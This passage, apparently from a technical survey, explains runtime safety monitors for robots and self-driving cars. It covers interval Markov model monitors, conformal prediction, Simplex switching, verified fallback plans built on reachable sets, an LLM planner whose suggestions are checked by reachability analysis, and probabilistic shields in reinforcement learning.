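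If the model doesn't change, a program can calculate rₕ(s) before the robot starts. Each update then takes at most n² multiplications for n states, and far fewer if each state leads to only a few others. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* that if the model is correct, no other estimate based on the same observations has a lower mean squared error.

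The designer still has to choose the risk at which the monitor raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more dangerous situations but produces more false alarms. "Verified fallback plans" and "Shields when the effects of actions are random" cover what the robot should do after an alarm.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

The stall rate of 0.1 has to come from somewhere. If the designer knows only that it lies between 0.05 and 0.2, the risk after an alarm could take a range of values:

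| Stall rate | Probability of a stall after an alarm | Collision risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.059 |
| 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.094 |
| 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.133 |

A cautious monitor uses the highest value, 0.133. With a threshold of 0.1, it would warn the robot, while a monitor that assumed a stall rate of 0.1 would not.

Skurka and colleagues apply this idea to hidden Markov models, which describe a system that moves randomly between hidden states and produces noisy observations. In an interval hidden Markov model, each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single value. The monitor reports the highest risk under any model within these ranges. If the true system is one of these models, the reported risk is never lower than the risk computed from the exact probabilities.

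Finding that maximum is harder than it was in the table. Raising the probability of moving to a dangerous state may increase the risk, but it may also make that state harder to reconcile with what the robot has observed. Skurka and colleagues solve the problem in four steps:

1. They make a copy of the model's states for each observation so far.
2. From each state in the last copy, they add a transition to "violation", whose probability is the highest possible rₕ(s), and another to "no violation".
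3. They treat the choice of probabilities within each range as the action of an imaginary opponent, which turns the model into an MDP.
4. They calculate how likely the opponent can make a violation, given the observations. A known conversion reduces this to an ordinary MDP problem.

They prove that a program can decide in polynomial time whether the result exceeds a given threshold. But the calculation grows with the number of observations, whereas an ordinary filter does the same amount of work in every cycle. A robot that runs all day would have to restart the monitor from time to time or use only recent observations.

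### Learning the ranges

The ranges come from recorded runs. Each one starts out almost as wide as possible, and data gradually narrow it. The designer also chooses a strength n, which determines how many observations the starting range is worth. If the system has been in a state N times and made a particular transition k times, the new limits are

(n · old limit + k) / (n + N).

Suppose the estimated range for the probability of a stall starts at 0.01 to 0.99, with a strength of 10. The range narrows to 0.09 to 0.19 after 9 stalls in 90 crossings, and to 0.099 to 0.110 after 90 stalls in 900 crossings.

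Skurka and colleagues prove that the ranges converge to the true probabilities as the number of observations, N, goes to infinity. This doesn't guarantee that a range contains the true probability at any particular time, but the guarantee about risk depends on it doing so. More data can even make a range less likely to contain the true probability, because the range's width shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the random error in the observed rate shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N.

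Suppose the true stall rate in the example is 0.1. After a single update with 90 crossings, the chance that the upper limit is below 0.1 is less than 1 in 10,000. With 900 crossings it is about 17%, and with 9,000 it is about 38%. When the limit is too low, the error would usually be small, but designers could no longer claim that the monitor's estimate is always cautious. Those who need that claim could use statistical confidence intervals, which narrow more slowly.

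To make better use of the data, the learning program also calculates the lowest possible risk for a sample of observation sequences. Where the highest and lowest possible risks are far apart, it collects more runs that pass through similar states. In one test, this produced an equally good monitor while exploring about two thirds as many states, but in another it made little difference.

### Tests on aircraft and robots

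Skurka and colleagues tested their monitors on simulated problems, including a robot trying to avoid another robot and an aircraft landing on a runway that ground vehicles cross. Because they knew the exact probabilities, they could compare every estimate with the ideal one.

In a typical robot problem, the interval monitor almost always overestimated the risk, while a monitor that learned single probabilities from the data underestimated it in nearly half the cases. Most of these underestimates were small, but in a problem designed to contain rare, dangerous states, the single-probability monitor rated some high risks as low. The interval monitor avoided this mistake because the data contained few examples of those states, which kept their probability ranges wide.

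The interval monitor did worse when Skurka and colleagues withheld some of the state variables, and in a version of Snakes and Ladders it underestimated a significant number of risks. No choice of ranges can correct for a missing variable, because the true system is no longer one of the models the ranges cover.

It also had trouble with large problems. For an aircraft model with about 10,800 states, every monitor tested gave estimates far from the ideal. Learning for a model with twice as many states didn't finish within 12 hours.

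They reported computing times for a robot problem with 2,161 states, 12 observations and a horizon of 20 steps:

| Monitor | Time to learn | Time per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model with single probabilities | 9 s | 1.8 ms |
| Interval hidden Markov model | 110 s | 20 ms |
| Regression from observations to risk | 10 s | 0.003 ms |
| Conformal prediction, on a graphics processor | 345 s | 1.6 ms |

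The interval monitor would use a fifth of the warehouse robot's 100 ms cycle. Skurka and colleagues hadn't optimized it for speed, so a more efficient program might take less time. Regression was by far the fastest method, but its estimates were much less accurate.

### Checking that reality still fits the model

A designer can also monitor whether the model is still correct. ModelPlex does this for systems already proved safe. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends it to systems with imprecise sensors and motors.

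If a car monitors only its distance to the car in front, the alarm may come too late to brake, as it may with a monitor for "never collides". The proof therefore has to show that every run of the model is safe, including everything that follows from the current state. For a car, this leads to a condition on stopping distance, which depends on speed.

The proof applies to the real system only while the system behaves like the model. ModelPlex turns the model into an arithmetic formula that compares two successive measurements. The formula is true if some run of the model could lead from the first to the second.

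Suppose the robot is moving at 3 cm per cycle and brakes. In its model, each cycle of braking reduces the speed by 1 cm per cycle, give or take 0.2, so the next speed should be between 1.8 and 2.2 cm per cycle. If it is 2.5, the wheels may be slipping, and the proof that the robot will stop before the aisle no longer applies.

Sensor errors make the check less sensitive. If every speed reading can be wrong by up to 0.1, the monitor has to accept anything from 1.6 to 2.4. Suppose the brakes reduce the speed by only 0.7 per cycle, less than the model's minimum of 0.8, and the readings are exact. The readings are then 3.0, 2.3, 1.6 and 0.9, and every successive pair passes the test. But after three cycles, the reading should be at most 3.1 − 3 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.8. Comparing the first and last readings therefore reveals a problem that comparing successive readings doesn't.

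Mitsch and Platzer's safety guarantee after a failed check depends on when the check fails. If the controller proposes an action that the model doesn't allow, the monitor can replace it before it takes effect, and the system stays safe. If the physical behaviour doesn't fit the model, the monitor can detect this only from the next measurement. Their theorem shows that the system would have stayed safe if the fallback had begun when the deviation did. But the fallback begins one measurement later, when the system may already have left the states that the proof covers.

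The monitor evaluates the same formula at each measurement, so the computation per measurement doesn't grow during the run. Other programs can turn the formula into verified machine code. Mitsch and Platzer derive the formula through an offline proof, which a designer has to repeat after changing the model.

A check of this kind can't detect that stalls have become more common than the model assumes, because no single run can show that. The robot has to count stalls over multiple runs. If the stall rate is at most 0.2, the probability of 10 or more stalls in 20 crossings is at most about 0.3%, so that result would be good evidence that the model is wrong, but the robot would have to stall in the aisle at least ten times to produce it.

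### Safety margins from past errors

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, uses the past errors of a prediction program to set a safety margin. It works with any such program and needs no model of the system.

Suppose the program predicts how close the nearest vehicle will come to the robot during a crossing. The designer records 99 crossings that were not used to train the program. For each one, the error is the predicted distance minus the actual distance, so a large error means the vehicle came much closer than predicted. The designer takes the 90th smallest error as the margin. If this margin is 30 cm, the monitor subtracts 30 cm from every new prediction and raises an alarm if the result is zero or less.

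With a probability of at least 90%, the actual distance in the next crossing will be no smaller than the prediction minus the margin. The proof only requires the 100 crossings to be exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so 90% of the time it is among the 90 smallest and no larger than the margin. For n crossings and an allowed error rate α, the margin is the error with rank

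⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

This guarantee holds however bad the predictions are, but poor predictions produce a large margin and many unnecessary alarms. During execution, the monitor only has to make one prediction and subtract a fixed number.

The guarantee limits the probability of a collision without an alarm to 10%, which is weak because only 2% of crossings in the aisle example end in a collision. A useful α has to be well below 0.02. For α = 0.001, the designer needs at least 999 recorded crossings, because otherwise the required rank is higher than n.

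The 90% is also an average over all kinds of crossing. Suppose 5% of crossings take place on a wet floor, where the margin is never large enough. The guarantee can still hold if the margin is large enough in 94.7% of dry-floor crossings, since 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 0.90.

If the weather then changes and half the crossings are on a wet floor, the margin is large enough in only 0.5 × 0.947 = 47% of them. The calculation doesn't show the change, because it still uses the old data. Coverage can fall by at most the total variation distance between the old and new conditions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two. Here that distance is 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45, so coverage can't fall below 45%. If the designer knows how much more common wet floors have become, the program can give the recorded wet crossings more weight and calculate a larger margin.

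Skurka and colleagues found that the conformal monitor in their comparison was much less accurate than their own. They attribute this to the conformal monitor being designed for systems without random dynamics. Their result is therefore little evidence about conformal prediction in general.

A robot's consecutive decision cycles are not exchangeable. For example, a vehicle that is close now will probably still be close 100 ms later. The usual solution is to treat a whole crossing as one example and use its largest error, which also avoids combining the error rates of many separate predictions.

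The monitor can change the conditions it was calibrated for. If the designer calibrated it on crossings in which the robot ignored alarms, the robot will behave differently from those recordings once it brakes in response to alarms, and drivers may respond to the braking. Recording new crossings with the alarms in use gives a new margin, which changes when the robot brakes and so changes the data again.

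## Verified fallback plans

An alarm is useful only if the agent still has a safe action available. The methods below therefore ensure that, before each action, the agent has a fallback plan that a program has already checked. The planner can then be late or wrong without causing an accident, if the assumptions behind the check are true.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, combines a complex controller that performs well but is unverified, a simpler controller that is proven to keep the system safe, and a rule that determines which of them controls the machine. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, compare it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, in which the student can drive as long as the instructor can still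 prevent an accident.

The complex controller should act only if the safety controller could still recover in the next cycle. Always using the safety controller would be safe but would leave the complex one unused, and a system that waited for visible danger would often switch to the safety controller too late.

Suppose the warehouse robot is again 9 cm from the edge of the aisle, moving at 3 cm per cycle, and can change its speed by 1 cm per cycle in each cycle. The safety controller simply brakes. The complex controller always tries to speed up:

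| Distance to the edge | Proposed speed | Distance needed to stop | Controller used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 cm | 4 cm per cycle | 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 cm | Safety controller, which brakes to 2 |
| 7 cm | 3 cm per cycle | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cm | Complex controller |
| 4 cm | 4 cm per cycle | 10 cm | Safety controller, which brakes to 2 |
| 2 cm | 3 cm per cycle | 6 cm | Safety controller, which brakes to 1 |

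The robot is now 1 cm from the edge, and one more cycle of braking brings it to rest there. Its motion is jerky because the rule allows only the two controllers, even though the robot could safely have kept its speed of 3 in the first cycle.

Musau and colleagues applied Simplex to one-tenth-scale racing cars. Their switching rule uses a reachable set, which contains all the states a system could be in at a given time under any allowed inputs and disturbances. In each cycle, a program computes the states the car could reach over a short horizon if it followed the complex controller. If this set touches an obstacle or the predicted positions of another car, the safety controller takes over. The computation doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so the same rule works with a neural network or a conventional path follower.

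The rule assumes that other cars keep their speed and direction throughout the horizon, which a racing driver might not do. It also detects a coming collision without proving that the safety controller can still avoid it. That depends on whether the horizon is long enough for the car to brake or steer away.

### An induction over decision cycles

A vehicle can also store a complete fallback plan, which leads to a safe state and which a program has verified in advance. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe the procedure for a car:

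1. The car starts at a standstill in a place where it can safely stay. Its first fallback plan is to remain there.
2. In each cycle, any planner the designer likes proposes a trajectory, usually a comfortable one that fits what other road users will probably do.
3. The checker calculates how long the car could follow this trajectory and still have a safe way out. It then looks for a fallback plan that starts at that point.
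4. If the first part of the trajectory and the fallback plan are both safe whatever the other road users legally do, the car adopts the two as its new verified trajectory.
5. If the checker finds no such combination in time, the car continues along its previous verified trajectory, including the fallback plan at the end.

The proof is by induction. The car begins with a verified trajectory. If it has one in any cycle, it also has one in the next, because it either adopts a new verified trajectory or keeps the old one. This resembles recursive feasibility in model predictive control, except that the proof holds for any planner.

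A missed cycle doesn't always make the car brake. Suppose its verified trajectory allows two cycles of normal driving before the fallback begins:

| Cycle | New proposal | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The checker verifies it | Adopts the trajectory and drives normally |
| 2 | The planner is late | Drives normally, as the stored trajectory allows |
| 3 | The checker rejects it | Starts to brake |
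| 4 | The checker verifies it | Stops braking and follows the new trajectory |

A late planner or checker therefore delays the car but doesn't make it unsafe. Only the controller that follows the stored trajectory must always run on time.

The fallback plan must end in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely. One way to ensure this is to leave enough room to stop even if the car in front brakes as hard as it can. If the car in front can brake at least as hard as the car behind it, the necessary gap is

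v²/(2a) − v_f²/(2a_f) + v·δ,

where v and a are the speed and braking rate of the car behind, v_f and a_f are those of the car in front, and δ is the reaction time. In their driving tests, Pek and Althoff set a to 4 m/s², a_f to 5 m/s² and δ to 0.3 seconds. If both cars are travelling at 13.9 m/s, or 50 km/h, the gap must be 24.15 − 19.32 + 4.17 = 9.0 metres. If the car in front is already stationary, the gap must be 28.3 metres.

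A smaller gap can be enough if the car has room to swerve into the next lane. The checker tries braking first, because passengers usually prefer it, and considers swerving only if braking would be too late. It finds the fallback by solving one small optimisation problem for the motion along the road and another for the sideways motion. The optimiser can handle only linear limits, so Pek and Althoff replace the curved formula for the gap with straight lines that slightly overstate it.

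### Where other road users could be

To verify a trajectory, the checker needs the reachable set of every nearby road user. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s and can brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s². It doesn't reverse, and it obeys a speed limit of 15 m/s. Measured from its current position, it could be anywhere between these points:

| Time from now | Nearest point | Furthest point without the speed limit | Furthest point with the speed limit |
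|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 7.5 m | 12.5 m | 12.5 m |
| 2 s | 10 m | 30 m | 27.5 m |
| 3 s | 10 m | 52.5 m | 42.5 m |

After one second the car is somewhere within a 5-metre stretch, but after three seconds the stretch is 32.5 metres long. A real checker also accounts for steering, the car's size and measurement errors.

Checkers make the reachable sets of other cars smaller by assuming that drivers follow traffic rules, such as staying in their lanes. Without this assumption, the reachable sets of oncoming cars would soon cover the whole road, and the checker could hardly ever verify a plan to drive past one. The checker drops the assumption for a car only after the sensors detect that car breaking a rule.

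A program usually can't compute a reachable set exactly, so it uses an over-approximation, a larger set that certainly contains the exact one. A trajectory that avoids the larger set also avoids the exact one, so the proof remains sound. But the car may reject a safe trajectory because it crosses an area that no road user could reach. A set that is too small is far worse, because if it omits even one possible movement, the checker can approve a trajectory that leads to a collision.

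Some road users are hidden from a self-driving car's sensors. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) gives the example of a container that hides a car approaching a junction. The paper's program finds each edge of the sensors' view where a vehicle with right of way could emerge, and places an imaginary vehicle there. This vehicle can have any position along the edge and a range of directions and speeds, such as up to 110% of the speed limit. The simulated sensor has a range of 50 metres. A hidden vehicle just beyond that range, travelling at 15 m/s, would arrive in 3.3 seconds, so the self-driving car must be able to stop or clear the junction by then.

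### Working backwards from a collision

Even an exact reachable set can make a car too cautious. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* that a planner that avoids everywhere another car might be in three seconds doesn't account for its own car's ability to react in that time. This rules out more usable space as the planning horizon gets longer.

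Their program works backwards from collisions to find every combination of relative position and motion from which the other car could force one, however well the automated car responded. Outside this set, the automated car can always avoid a collision. The calculation is too slow to finish within a decision cycle, so they run it beforehand and store the results in a table. During the drive, the controller looks up the current situation in the table 100 times a second.

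Near the boundary of the set, the controller rules out the controls that would cross it and chooses the remaining one that best fits the plan, rather than handing over to a separate safety controller. Leung and colleagues tested this with a full-size car that had to swap lanes with another car beside it. The ride was smoother than with a switching rule, at a similar level of safety. Their table covers only two cars, though, and each further car would add more variables to a calculation that already takes a lot of computing.

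### From recorded traffic to a real car

*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) demonstrated an early version of online verification in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, drew wider attention. It used critical situations recorded in real city traffic. In one test, the planner ignored other road users, but the simulated car still followed only verified trajectories.

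TUM's press release *Security software for autonomous vehicles* reports that the safety module did not make the car drive any worse in these simulations. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, the roboticist Noel Sharkey called the work a step in the right direction but objected that its practical value had been oversold, because all the tests were simulations. Another expert pointed out that the method apparently doesn't account for uncertainty in what the car detects.

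Pek and Althoff's tests with a BMW 7-series partly answer Sharkey's objection. They carried out 127 driving experiments and describe three in detail:

| Danger | Response | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| A foam car stands in the lane, and the planner chooses random speeds and weaves from side to side | Brakes to a standstill | 13 ms |
| A simulated car cuts in and brakes hard | Swerves onto the shoulder | 26 ms |
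| A foam pedestrian stands by the lane, and the software simulates it stepping out | Swerves into the next lane, then stops | 23 ms |

The car avoided a collision in all 127 experiments, which show that a real car can follow the computed fallback plans, including swerves at about 12 m/s. But the obstacles were foam or simulated, so the tests are weak evidence of how well the system would detect real people and cars.

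Pek and Althoff also wanted to know how often the checker would intervene in ordinary traffic. A person drove the BMW four times along a 17 km route near Munich, and they ran the checker on the recordings afterwards. They report the drive with the most interventions. The checker made 6,157 attempts to verify the driver's current course and failed 101 times, or 1.64%. The percentages they give for the causes correspond to these counts:

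| | Cause | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Justified | The driver was too close to the car in front | 26 |
| Justified | The car's picture of its surroundings was too uncertain | 18 |
| Justified | A pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 |
| Unjustified | The checker didn't know the right-of-way rules | 33 |
| Unjustified | The optimiser failed to find an existing fallback plan | 14 |
| Unjustified | A car left the mapped area | 7 |

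With more than four attempts per second, a failure rate of 1.64% amounts to one failure every 14 seconds on average. However, failures tend to come in groups, and many would have had little effect. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. The checker never controlled the car on these drives, so they provide no evidence of how the drivers behind would have reacted.

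### When the checker runs out of time

A busy junction may have more than 100 cars, cyclists and pedestrians, so the time needed for verification varies greatly. A checker that only simulated possible futures might have to leave some of them out. Gruber and Althoff, in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, instead start with very large reachable sets and refine them only where necessary. They use three models of each road user:

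- The first allows unlimited acceleration and only limits speed.
- The second also limits acceleration.
- The third assumes that the road user follows a lane.

Since each model produces an over-approximation, every real position lies in all three sets and therefore in their overlap. Take the car from the earlier table, one second from now. With only the speed limit, it could be up to 15 metres from its current position in any direction. If the automated car will be 20 metres ahead of that position, the first model is enough to rule out a collision. At 14 metres, the checker also needs the second model, which puts the other car at most 12.5 metres ahead. If the automated car will be 12 metres ahead but in the next lane, the checker needs the third. If it will be 12 metres ahead in the same lane, none of the models can rule out a collision. (These figures ignore the size of the cars.)

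The program saves more time by reusing old results. A prediction for one second from now remains valid when the car predicts again a tenth of a second later, because new measurements can only rule out possibilities. With a horizon of 17 steps and an unchanged plan, the program has to check only the last step. But if a driver has broken a rule since then, the old predictions may cover too few possibilities, so the program discards them.

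When there is no old result to reuse, the checker starts by assuming that the other road user could be anywhere. If the deadline interrupts it before it has ruled out every possible collision, it rejects the trajectory and the car uses its fallback plan. Stopping the checker early can therefore make the car more cautious but never less safe. If there is time left, the program refines the sets to make them more useful in later cycles.

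Gruber and Althoff compared this with a standard checker that always uses all three models:

| Scenario | Time with early stopping | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn at a junction with three other vehicles | 12 ms | 7.9 times |
| Lane change on a motorway with two other vehicles | 3 ms | 47.4 times |

At the junction, the standard checker would have taken about 95 ms, nearly all of the warehouse robot's 100 ms cycle. The speed-up was smaller there because one vehicle needed all three models. Both scenarios have far fewer than 100 road users, and the times are averages over ten runs on one thread of a laptop processor.

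Computers inside vehicles are often slower. The BMW had a desktop processor, but Pek and Althoff reduced its clock speed from 3.2 to 1.2 GHz to limit heat and power use. On the recorded drives, predicting the movements of other road users took 20.1 ms on average, and finding the fallback took 16.1 ms. These averages also don't give the worst-case time, which mainly affects how often a car with a stored fallback brakes unnecessarily.

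Machine learning can make the check much faster. Musau and colleagues describe earlier work by Allen and others that approximated reachable sets about 10,000 times as fast. But a learned approximation might miss a state that the system can reach, so it offers only a statistical guarantee.

### A language model proposes, reachability analysis rejects

Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SANDRA*, put a language model in the planner's place. In each cycle, their program does the following:

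1. It describes the road, the car's motion and the surrounding vehicles in words.
2. The language model ranks three pairs of actions, such as "accelerate" with "move to the right lane". There are four actions for speed and three for lanes, so 12 pairs are possible.
3. The program translates each pair into a formula in temporal logic, and can add formal versions of traffic rules.
4. Starting with the highest-ranked pair, it computes the states that the car could reach while satisfying the formula and avoiding other vehicles. If none remain at some point within the horizon, it rejects the pair.
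5. It passes on the first pair that survives. If there is none, or the model answers too late, the car uses its fallback plan.

In one example, a car approaches a junction at 7.7 m/s and the user has told it to drive faster. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, first suggests accelerating into the right lane. The reachable set becomes empty after 2.4 seconds because the vehicle ahead blocks every remaining position. The program also rejects the second suggestion, which is to keep the same speed in the right lane. The third suggestion, to slow down in the current lane, passes the collision check but fails when the program also checks the traffic rules. The car is too close to the vehicle ahead to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly, which another rule forbids unless there is a good reason. The car therefore uses its fallback plan and stops.

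In tests on 800 recorded city scenes, at least one of GPT-4o's three suggestions passed in about 99.8% of cases. The tests used the paths the other vehicles actually took, which is easier than allowing for every path they might have taken.

Lin and colleagues then simulated motorway driving, with 30 runs in each of three settings. They compared SANDRA with DiLu, an earlier system in which a language model drives without formal verification:

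| System | Four lanes, lighter traffic | Four lanes, denser traffic | Five lanes, denser traffic | Time steps using the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93.3% | 53.3% | 76.7% | None |
| SANDRA, most likely movements | 83.3% | 73.3% | 83.3% | 6.5–7.3% |
| SANDRA, most likely movements and traffic rules | 100% | 96.7% | 100% | 25.0–26.1% |
| SANDRA, all allowed movements | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3.8–7.9% |
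| SANDRA, all allowed movements and traffic rules | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25.8–26.9% |

The middle columns show the percentage of runs without a collision. Checking only the most likely movements of other vehicles did not prevent every collision, even with traffic rules. Checking all allowed movements did, and it hardly slowed the car in lighter traffic, where it covered 113.6 metres compared with DiLu's 116.5. Adding the traffic rules reduced the distance to 85.6 metres, partly because most runs began with the cars too close together.

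These results don't show that SANDRA can drive in real time. The simulated car made five decisions per second, but GPT-4o took an average of 5.56 seconds to answer in the timing tests. The simulation must have paused while the model answered. On a real road, the model's answer would have arrived long after the 1.6 seconds covered by the check on all allowed movements. A much smaller Qwen3 model took 0.67 seconds, which is still more than three decision cycles.

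Verification took 0.033 seconds on average. Checking all 12 pairs was faster than waiting for a language model, so a designer could check them first and let the model choose among those that pass. The program would have to check the chosen pair again, because the traffic would have moved by the time the model answered.

The check itself also has a gap, because Lin and colleagues over-approximate the automated car's own reachable set. If this larger set is empty, the action is certainly impossible, but if it isn't, the real car might still be unable to reach any state in it. Over-approximating is cautious for other vehicles but optimistic for one's own. The guarantee therefore depends on finding an actual trajectory or having a verified fallback plan. In the motorway simulation, the fallback was only stronger braking, so the perfect scores there are test results and don't demonstrate the full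 proof.

### What "legally safe" promises

Pek and colleagues call a car legally safe if it never causes an accident while others obey the traffic rules. Lin and colleagues use the term for a car that can't cause any traffic-rule violations. Their standard is stricter in some situations. In the junction example, slowing down passed the collision check but broke a traffic rule.

Neither definition guarantees that nobody will be hurt. For example, Pek and Althoff's checker ignores vehicles behind the car in its own lane, because they have a duty to keep their distance. If the car brakes for a false alarm and a truck that was following too closely hits it, the car has still met the standard, even if its passengers are hurt. Pek and Althoff count it as an advantage that, after a collision, the verification can be used to show that someone else broke the rules.

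The proof also depends on perception, because Gruber and Althoff assume that the sensors detect every relevant road user. The method for hidden vehicles covers areas that the software marks as out of view, but it can't help if the software mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow and marks the area as empty. The model of the car's motion can also be wrong. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² from 13.9 m/s on a dry road needs about 24 metres to stop, but about 48 if ice halves its deceleration. Engineers can add a margin for such errors, but it has to be large enough for the worst conditions in which the car will drive.

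Finally, a fallback plan must end in a safe state that the agent can reach. A delivery robot can usually stop, but a car that stops on a railway crossing or in a fast motorway lane may be in more danger than before. Lin and colleagues suggest that on a motorway the fallback could end by switching to a verified cruise controller that keeps a safe distance. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its fallback must include a reachable landing site.

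Even a simple action must be checked before it counts as a verified fallback. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Spieker, Le Large and Lauer, 2024) describes a system that checks one behaviour after another until one passes. If none does, it uses a last resort that doesn't have to pass the check. In the paper's Pac-Man example, the last resort is to stand still, so the system always has a command, but a ghost can still catch Pac-Man.

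For the warehouse robot, the main difficulty is that a reachable set does not distinguish unlikely outcomes from likely ones. A checker that uses reachable sets would therefore reject every crossing, as model checking before deployment would, even if the probability of a stall were one in a billion. Blocking only the actions that are too risky requires probabilities, which "Shields when the effects of actions are random" discusses.

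## Shields when the effects of actions are random

A shield uses a model of the environment to block or replace unsafe actions, whatever planner proposed them. The model can include the probability of each outcome, which the reachable sets in the last section cannot. Much of the research on shields concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error and may try dangerous actions along the way.

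### The classical shield

The shield that Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues described for learning agents in 2018 is meant to ensure that a violation never happens. A program prepares it before the agent starts:

1. It begins with every state that isn't already a violation.
2. It removes each state in which every action could lead to a violation or to a state it has already removed.
3. It repeats step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.

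During execution, the shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes are among the remaining states.

Take the braking robot from the last section, 9 cm from the edge of the aisle at a speed of 3 cm per cycle, which it can change by 1 in each cycle. If it speeds up to 4, it will be 5 cm from the edge with a speed of 4. The program removes that state in the third round:

| Round | Distance to the edge | Speed | Why the program removes the state |
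|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 cm | 2 | The robot crosses the edge even if it brakes |
| 2 | 2 cm | 3 | Braking leads to the state above, and any higher speed takes the robot over the edge |
| 3 | 5 cm | 4 | Braking leads to the state above, and any higher speed leads to a state removed in round 1 |

The shield therefore blocks a speed of 4 but allows 3 or 2, whereas the Simplex rule made the robot brake to 2.

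Each check covers only one action, but together the checks prevent violations forever. The agent starts in one of the remaining states, and every allowed action leads to another of them. Every remaining state has at least one allowed action, because the program removed the states without one in step 2.

The shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a removed state, from which no policy can rule out a violation. The shield therefore never changes the actions of a policy that already has no chance of a violation. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) call this property maximal permissiveness in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*.

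This works badly when most actions have some small chance of causing harm. At the aisle, the shield blocks every crossing because a collision is possible, and would do so even if the risk were one in a billion. One of Heck and colleagues' test problems is a grid of 15 cells with a pit and some slippery floor. The classical shield allowed only 2% of the choices made by an agent trained to collect rewards there.

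### Limits on single actions

In 2020, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues proposed a shield that tolerates a small risk. For each action, a program calculates the probability of a violation within a set number of steps if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield then compares this probability with a threshold.

Researchers define the threshold in several ways. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use the same absolute limit for every action. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) compares an action's probability of avoiding harm with the best probability available in that state. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, mainly compare the risks themselves. These definitions give different answers at the aisle, where crossing has a risk of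 0.02 and the detour has none:

| What the shield requires | Does it allow the crossing? |
|---|---|
| Risk of at most λ | Yes, if λ is at least 0.02 |
| Probability of avoiding harm at least λ times the best available | Yes, if λ is at most 0.98 |
| δ times the risk no higher than the lowest available risk | No, for any δ above 0 |

The last rule blocks the crossing because no positive number is less than or equal to zero. Heck and colleagues found that a shield with this rule was as strict as the classical one in their experiments, because a completely safe policy existed in all their test problems.

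A relative threshold always leaves the agent at least one action, because it never blocks the safest one. But as Scarbro and colleagues point out, even the safest action may be very dangerous. An absolute threshold can block every action. For example, if the model treats a stall as a separate state, a stalled robot has a collision risk of 0.2 whatever it does, so a threshold of 0.03 leaves it with no allowed action. Scarbro and colleagues call this a stuck state and suggest that the system could stop operating or hand control to a person. When Könighofer and colleagues use an absolute threshold, they instead let the agent take the safest available action, even though its risk exceeds the threshold.

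Small risks also add up. Suppose the robot's risk of a collision must be at most 0.05 for a whole run, and the shield's limit is 0.03 per action. Each crossing has a risk of 0.02, so the shield allows all of them. After three crossings, the probability of a collision is

1 − 0.98³ = 0.0588,

which is over the budget. The shield can't prevent this because it considers only the current state. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that ignoring the risk already taken keeps the computation manageable.

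Scarbro and colleagues prove a limit on the total for absolute thresholds. If the agent starts in a safe state and never gets stuck, its risk over n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

With λ = 0.03 and 600 decisions, this bound is practically 1. Lowering it to 0.05 would require a λ of about 0.000085, and the shield would then block every crossing. Calculating further ahead doesn't improve the bound, although it can make a particular system safer.

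### Why no shield can give both guarantees

A shield with a memory could keep track of the risk already taken. But Heck and colleagues prove that even such a shield can't provide both guarantees of the classical shield when the limit is on probability. No shield can keep every agent within the limit and also leave unchanged every policy that already respects it.

Their proof uses a very small example. A random event sends the agent into one of two rooms, with equal probability. In each room, the agent can take a harmless action or one that is certain to cause a violation. The probability of a violation must be at most 0.5:

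| Choice in the left room | Choice in the right room | Probability of a violation | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | 0 | Yes |
| Harmful | Harmless | 0.5 | Yes |
| Harmless | Harmful | 0.5 | Yes |
| Harmful | Harmful | 1 | No |

Suppose the agent is in the left room and proposes the harmful action. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the policy that is harmful only on the left, even though that policy is within the limit. If the shield allows the action, it must block the harmful action in the right room, because otherwise an agent could be harmful in both rooms. But it then interferes with the policy that is harmful only on the right.

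The probability of a violation depends on the agent's choices in both rooms, but each run passes through only one of them. While the agent is in the left room, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the right one. A longer record of the past wouldn't help, because it still wouldn't include that choice.

The same argument works for any limit strictly between 0 and 1. For a limit of 0.05, for example, we can add an earlier random event so that the agent reaches the two rooms only one time in ten.

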